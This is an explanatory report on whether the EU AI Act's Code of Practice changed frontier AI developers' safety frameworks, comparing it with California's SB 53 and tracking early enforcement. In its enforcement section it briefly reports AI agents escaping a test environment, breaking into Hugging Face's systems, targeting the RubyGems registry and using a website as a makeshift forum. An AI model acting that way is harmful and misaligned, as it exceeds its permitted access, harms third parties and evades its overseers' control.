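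This reply has limits because signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company could keep testing its models while becoming more tolerant of bad results. The effect is also hard to observe, since it consists of companies not making cuts they would otherwise have made. Better evidence would come from a developer that weakened its voluntary policies but kept the parts that the Code covers, especially if it said it kept them because of European law.

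### Where the views part

The two sides disagree partly about cause. Those who expect a worldwide effect believe the rules change what companies do, or at least prevent them from doing less, while those who think the Code recorded existing practice believe the leading developers would behave much the same without it. A practice that began after the EU required it, and that no earlier company policy or foreign law had called for, would support the first view.

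A company may adopt a practice because of the EU but confine it to European customers, which is easy to do with launch dates and product features. To show that the effect is worldwide, one would have to find the same practice in places where no law requires it.

The remaining disagreement is about whether compliance changes what data a company collects, how well it guards the weights and whether it holds back a dangerous model, or mostly produces documents for the AI Office. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found signatories no more open than other developers about training data or computing costs. However, under the Code most such disclosure goes to the AI Office rather than the public, so public openness is a poor measure of what has changed inside the companies.

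## What developers have done since the rules applied

Since the duties took effect in August 2025, the leading developers have rewritten their safety policies, and parts of the new versions come straight from the Code. The EU's influence on the rest is harder to judge, because several developers had such policies before the Code was drafted and a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires similar documents.

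### Practices older than the Code

While the Code was still a draft, Stelling and colleagues tested the idea that it wrote down existing practice. For *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), they searched companies' public documents, such as safety frameworks and model cards, for passages matching each safety measure in the third draft. They covered more than a dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

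This is good evidence that the drafters did not invent most of the safety chapter. It is weaker evidence about conduct, because the study collected what companies had written and did not present a match as proof of compliance. With five companies out of more than a dozen, many others may have had nothing in writing on a given measure, so that part of the Code may have been new to them.

Companies outside the EU and the United States had adopted similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such policies, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The common elements include capability thresholds and security for model weights, both of which the Code also requires. Anthropic links its risk practices to pledges companies made at the 2024 AI Seoul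 Summit and to a G7 code of conduct.

European rules could still have influenced policies that predate the final Code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the final Code with developers' policies, using Anthropic's from May 2025 and OpenAI's from April 2025. Both predate the final Code, but the AI Act had been law since 2024, so the companies knew roughly what rules to expect. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, is harder to attribute to European influence because it came before the Act became law.

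### California's overlapping law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, set out its requirements next to the Code's for staff at AI companies. The main differences are these:

| | California's law | The Code and the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP, with stricter duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | 10^25 FLOP |
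| Safety framework | Large developers must publish it and follow it | Full text goes to the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Testing | Company describes its own approach | Set standards, usually including outside evaluators |
| Harmful manipulation | Not listed | Listed |
| First incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

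Both laws cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and both require large developers to have a safety framework and report incidents. So a framework published in 2026 is not by itself evidence of European influence. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will make it even harder to tell which law led to a framework. It resembles California's law but requires incident reports within 72 hours and more detailed frameworks.

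Anthropic published its first compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. It presented the framework as its response to California's law "and other regulatory requirements", without naming the EU, and wrote that much of the content had evolved from practices it had followed for years. It also argued that a legal duty preserves voluntary practice, but it made this argument about California's law, which it said "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later" as competition grows.

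### The risk that only the Code lists

Harmful manipulation is a better test of the EU's influence, because the Code requires companies to assess that risk and California's law does not. Four large developers that signed the Code's safety chapter now include the risk in their frameworks.

xAI is the clearest case. In December 2025, xAI (2025) published a framework that named California's law and covered two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. The version from xAI (2026) that took effect on 30 June 2026 has four risk areas, including harmful manipulation, and its footnotes credit the Code's safety chapter for the terminology and the analysis behind the list. The change came a month before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

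Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it announced its compliance framework, but by July 2026 it listed manipulation among the risks the framework covers. OpenAI included manipulation in a framework it published in May 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for highly manipulative models in September 2025, about ten weeks after the Code came out. It attributed the update that included this threshold to work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice.

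Meta, which refused to sign, has no such category. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* focuses on chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Five companies are a small sample, and Google may have acted for its own reasons, but the split between the signatories and Meta is what one would expect if the Code had caused the change. The frameworks also describe how the companies handle their models generally and don't list risks separately for Europe.

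Google's current policy is a more ambiguous case. In a footnote on the wider discussion that informed it, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) links to documents from the British government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and an industry body, but none from the EU. Yet its glossary defines a model as one that displays "significant generality" and can perform "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The AI Act defines a general-purpose model in almost the same words, so Google's lawyers had probably read it.

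OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, has set no risk tiers for it and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. xAI's new framework has a subsection on each of the other three risks but none on manipulation. Anthropic covers manipulation in its compliance document, but its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company believes best practice should be, has no threshold for it.

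xAI's framework also became less specific in places as it moved closer to the Code. The December version said that xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lied in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty. The June version mentions risk tiers and acceptance criteria but gives no such numbers. xAI may have put them in the full document for the AI Office, in which case the regulator would know more than before and the public less.

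Security may be a more important change. Google's April 2026 update raised the protection it recommends for models with dangerous capabilities to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The Code requires companies to plan for these attackers at a minimum. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, gives background checks and dedicated insider-risk teams as examples of the new measures. xAI's written framework went further, adding state-sponsored attackers to a "Security Goal", a term the Code also uses. Because a company can hardly secure only the European copies of its weights, measures like these would protect the model everywhere. Neither framework shows how far the company has carried them out.

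### How OpenAI answers both laws

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit both California's law and the Code. It kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides legal responsibility between two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law for covered models in the United States. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code, and its board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". The document serves as both the full framework California requires and the public summary the Code calls for.

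OpenAI's risk process has no regional limits. The company applies it to the covered models it has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. The process in effect combines the Code and California's law. Its definition of severe harm includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which are the figures in California's law, and its list of risks includes harmful manipulation, which comes from the Code.

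Large developers can be fined in California for breaking their own published frameworks, so a commitment that OpenAI made because of the Code might become enforceable there. It is unclear whether this would apply to commitments on manipulation, which is not one of the catastrophic risks that the Californian law defines.

Some duties apply only in Europe. OpenAI commits to updating its model reports when a model's risks change materially, but only for models "subject to the EU AI Act". Its help page, *EU AI Act*, has a form for EU customers who want model documentation and for complaints under the copyright chapter. The page also links to the training-data summaries that the Act requires. Anyone in the world can read these, so that duty also benefits people outside Europe.

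OpenAI says its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers practices that go beyond current law. It does not depend on compute thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their voluntary policies separate from their compliance frameworks, while Google has a single document. The GovAI commentary considers the separation unnecessary. With separate documents, a company can weaken its voluntary policy without changing the one that regulators read.

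The Commission holds that a signatory's duties under the Code can extend to models it does not offer in Europe. In April 2026 Anthropic was discussing its models with the Commission, including cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU. A Commission spokesman said that the Code obliges Anthropic to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Landauro, 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). If companies accept this reading, a signatory could not avoid scrutiny of a model by keeping it out of Europe. The AI Act itself gives the Commission weaker grounds for such scrutiny, because the Act's duties depend on a model being on the EU market.

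### Meta's Muse models

Meta has not signed the Code but has continued to test its models and publish the results. In July 2026 it released Muse Spark 1.1 with a long evaluation report. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that the model reached Meta's "high risk" threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta released the model after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" in every area. The report looks much like what signatories publish, which supports the view that frontier developers would do much of this anyway. But Meta is also subject to the AI Act and California's law, so its conduct does not show what a developer would do with no legal duties.

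More capable models followed in September and October. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta offered the October model, Muse Wonder, to developers through its API and coding tool and planned to use it in the paid tier of its Muse agent. Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights, and Constantin wrote that this would determine the company's obligations under the AI Act. That is probably too strong. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) had noted a month earlier that the open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and a frontier model is very likely to be one.

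Meta's Muse agent launched in September but had not been released in the EU by November. The cause of the delay is not established. The AI Act requires no prior approval, and data protection law is at least as plausible an explanation, because an agent that acts on a person's behalf may handle messages and other personal data. Competition rules and ordinary product planning are also plausible. If European developers could already use the same models through the API, Meta's duties for those models applied before the agent arrived, so the need to meet them would not explain the delay. Either way, a later European launch would be a regional difference in release dates for an agent running on the same model.

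### Companies that cite the Act

The broadest data on the AI Act's reach come from a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of what almost 3,000 companies worldwide disclose about their use of AI. Nearly half of the companies that cite the Act are headquartered outside the EU, more of them in the United States than in any other country. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, presents this as evidence that the Act is already having a global effect.

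The figure is a share of the companies that cite the Act, and the article does not give how many of the 3,000 do. Few of those companies can be frontier developers, since only a handful of companies train frontier models. Most are presumably businesses that use AI or build it into products, and other parts of the Act apply to them. A company can also mention a law in its annual report without changing anything, and the article includes a related caveat that "influence is not the same as impact".

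Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) went further, describing these foreign companies as having "no legal obligation" to follow the Act. But a company based in Chicago may still be bound by it, because the Act also covers foreign companies that supply the EU market and, in some cases, those whose AI system's output is used there. Many of the companies may therefore be citing a law that binds them. Finding de facto diffusion in these data would require excluding every company with relevant business in Europe and then checking what the others actually do.

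### The enforcement record

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Shortly before, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office.

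The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have checked whether the rules cover their models, prepared their documentation and either signed the Code or complied in another way. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents foreign providers in the EU, so he saw the process firsthand, though he has a commercial interest in companies taking it seriously. He describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

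In September, OpenAI's incident reporting came into question after independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI had also not reported another incident, in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift forum.

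None of this proves a breach. The Act requires companies to report only "serious" incidents and is unclear about how serious they must be. On OpenAI's account, the RubyGems episode might not qualify. If the researchers are right, the case for reporting it is stronger, although an attempted attack may still fall short of the serious cybersecurity breach that the Code describes. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly. The episode also shows a weakness in the system, which is that the AI Office depends on companies to decide which incidents to report. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed further cases of models acting unexpectedly and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. These steps may be a response to European pressure, but they also followed bad publicity worldwide and public warnings from current and former employees of AI companies.

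The Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions concern how the companies run their models generally, so any resulting changes could easily extend beyond Europe.

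By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have announced any fine or finding of infringement against a provider of general-purpose models. That is not surprising four months after its powers began, but companies still have no example of how a breach is penalised. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, three civil society groups and their supporters asked EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if needed, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, since the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

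### Calls for binding American rules

In September 2026, OpenAI changed its position and called for binding national safety rules in the United States (Euronews, *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules*, 2026). That same month, Anthropic's chief executive called for developers to coordinate on better safety standards. The company had been asking for a federal law since 2025.

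European rules could have contributed, since signatories may want American rivals such as Meta to bear similar costs. But there are simpler explanations. OpenAI made its call a week after releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had delayed over cybersecurity concerns, and less than two months after the Hugging Face incident. Both companies also face a growing number of state laws, and a single federal standard could be easier to follow.

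Anthropic's 2025 proposal resembles California's law much more than it does the Code. It would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and test results and would protect whistleblowers, while leaving technical methods flexible. Its core points do not include outside evaluators or unredacted reports to a regulator, two of the Code's more demanding requirements.
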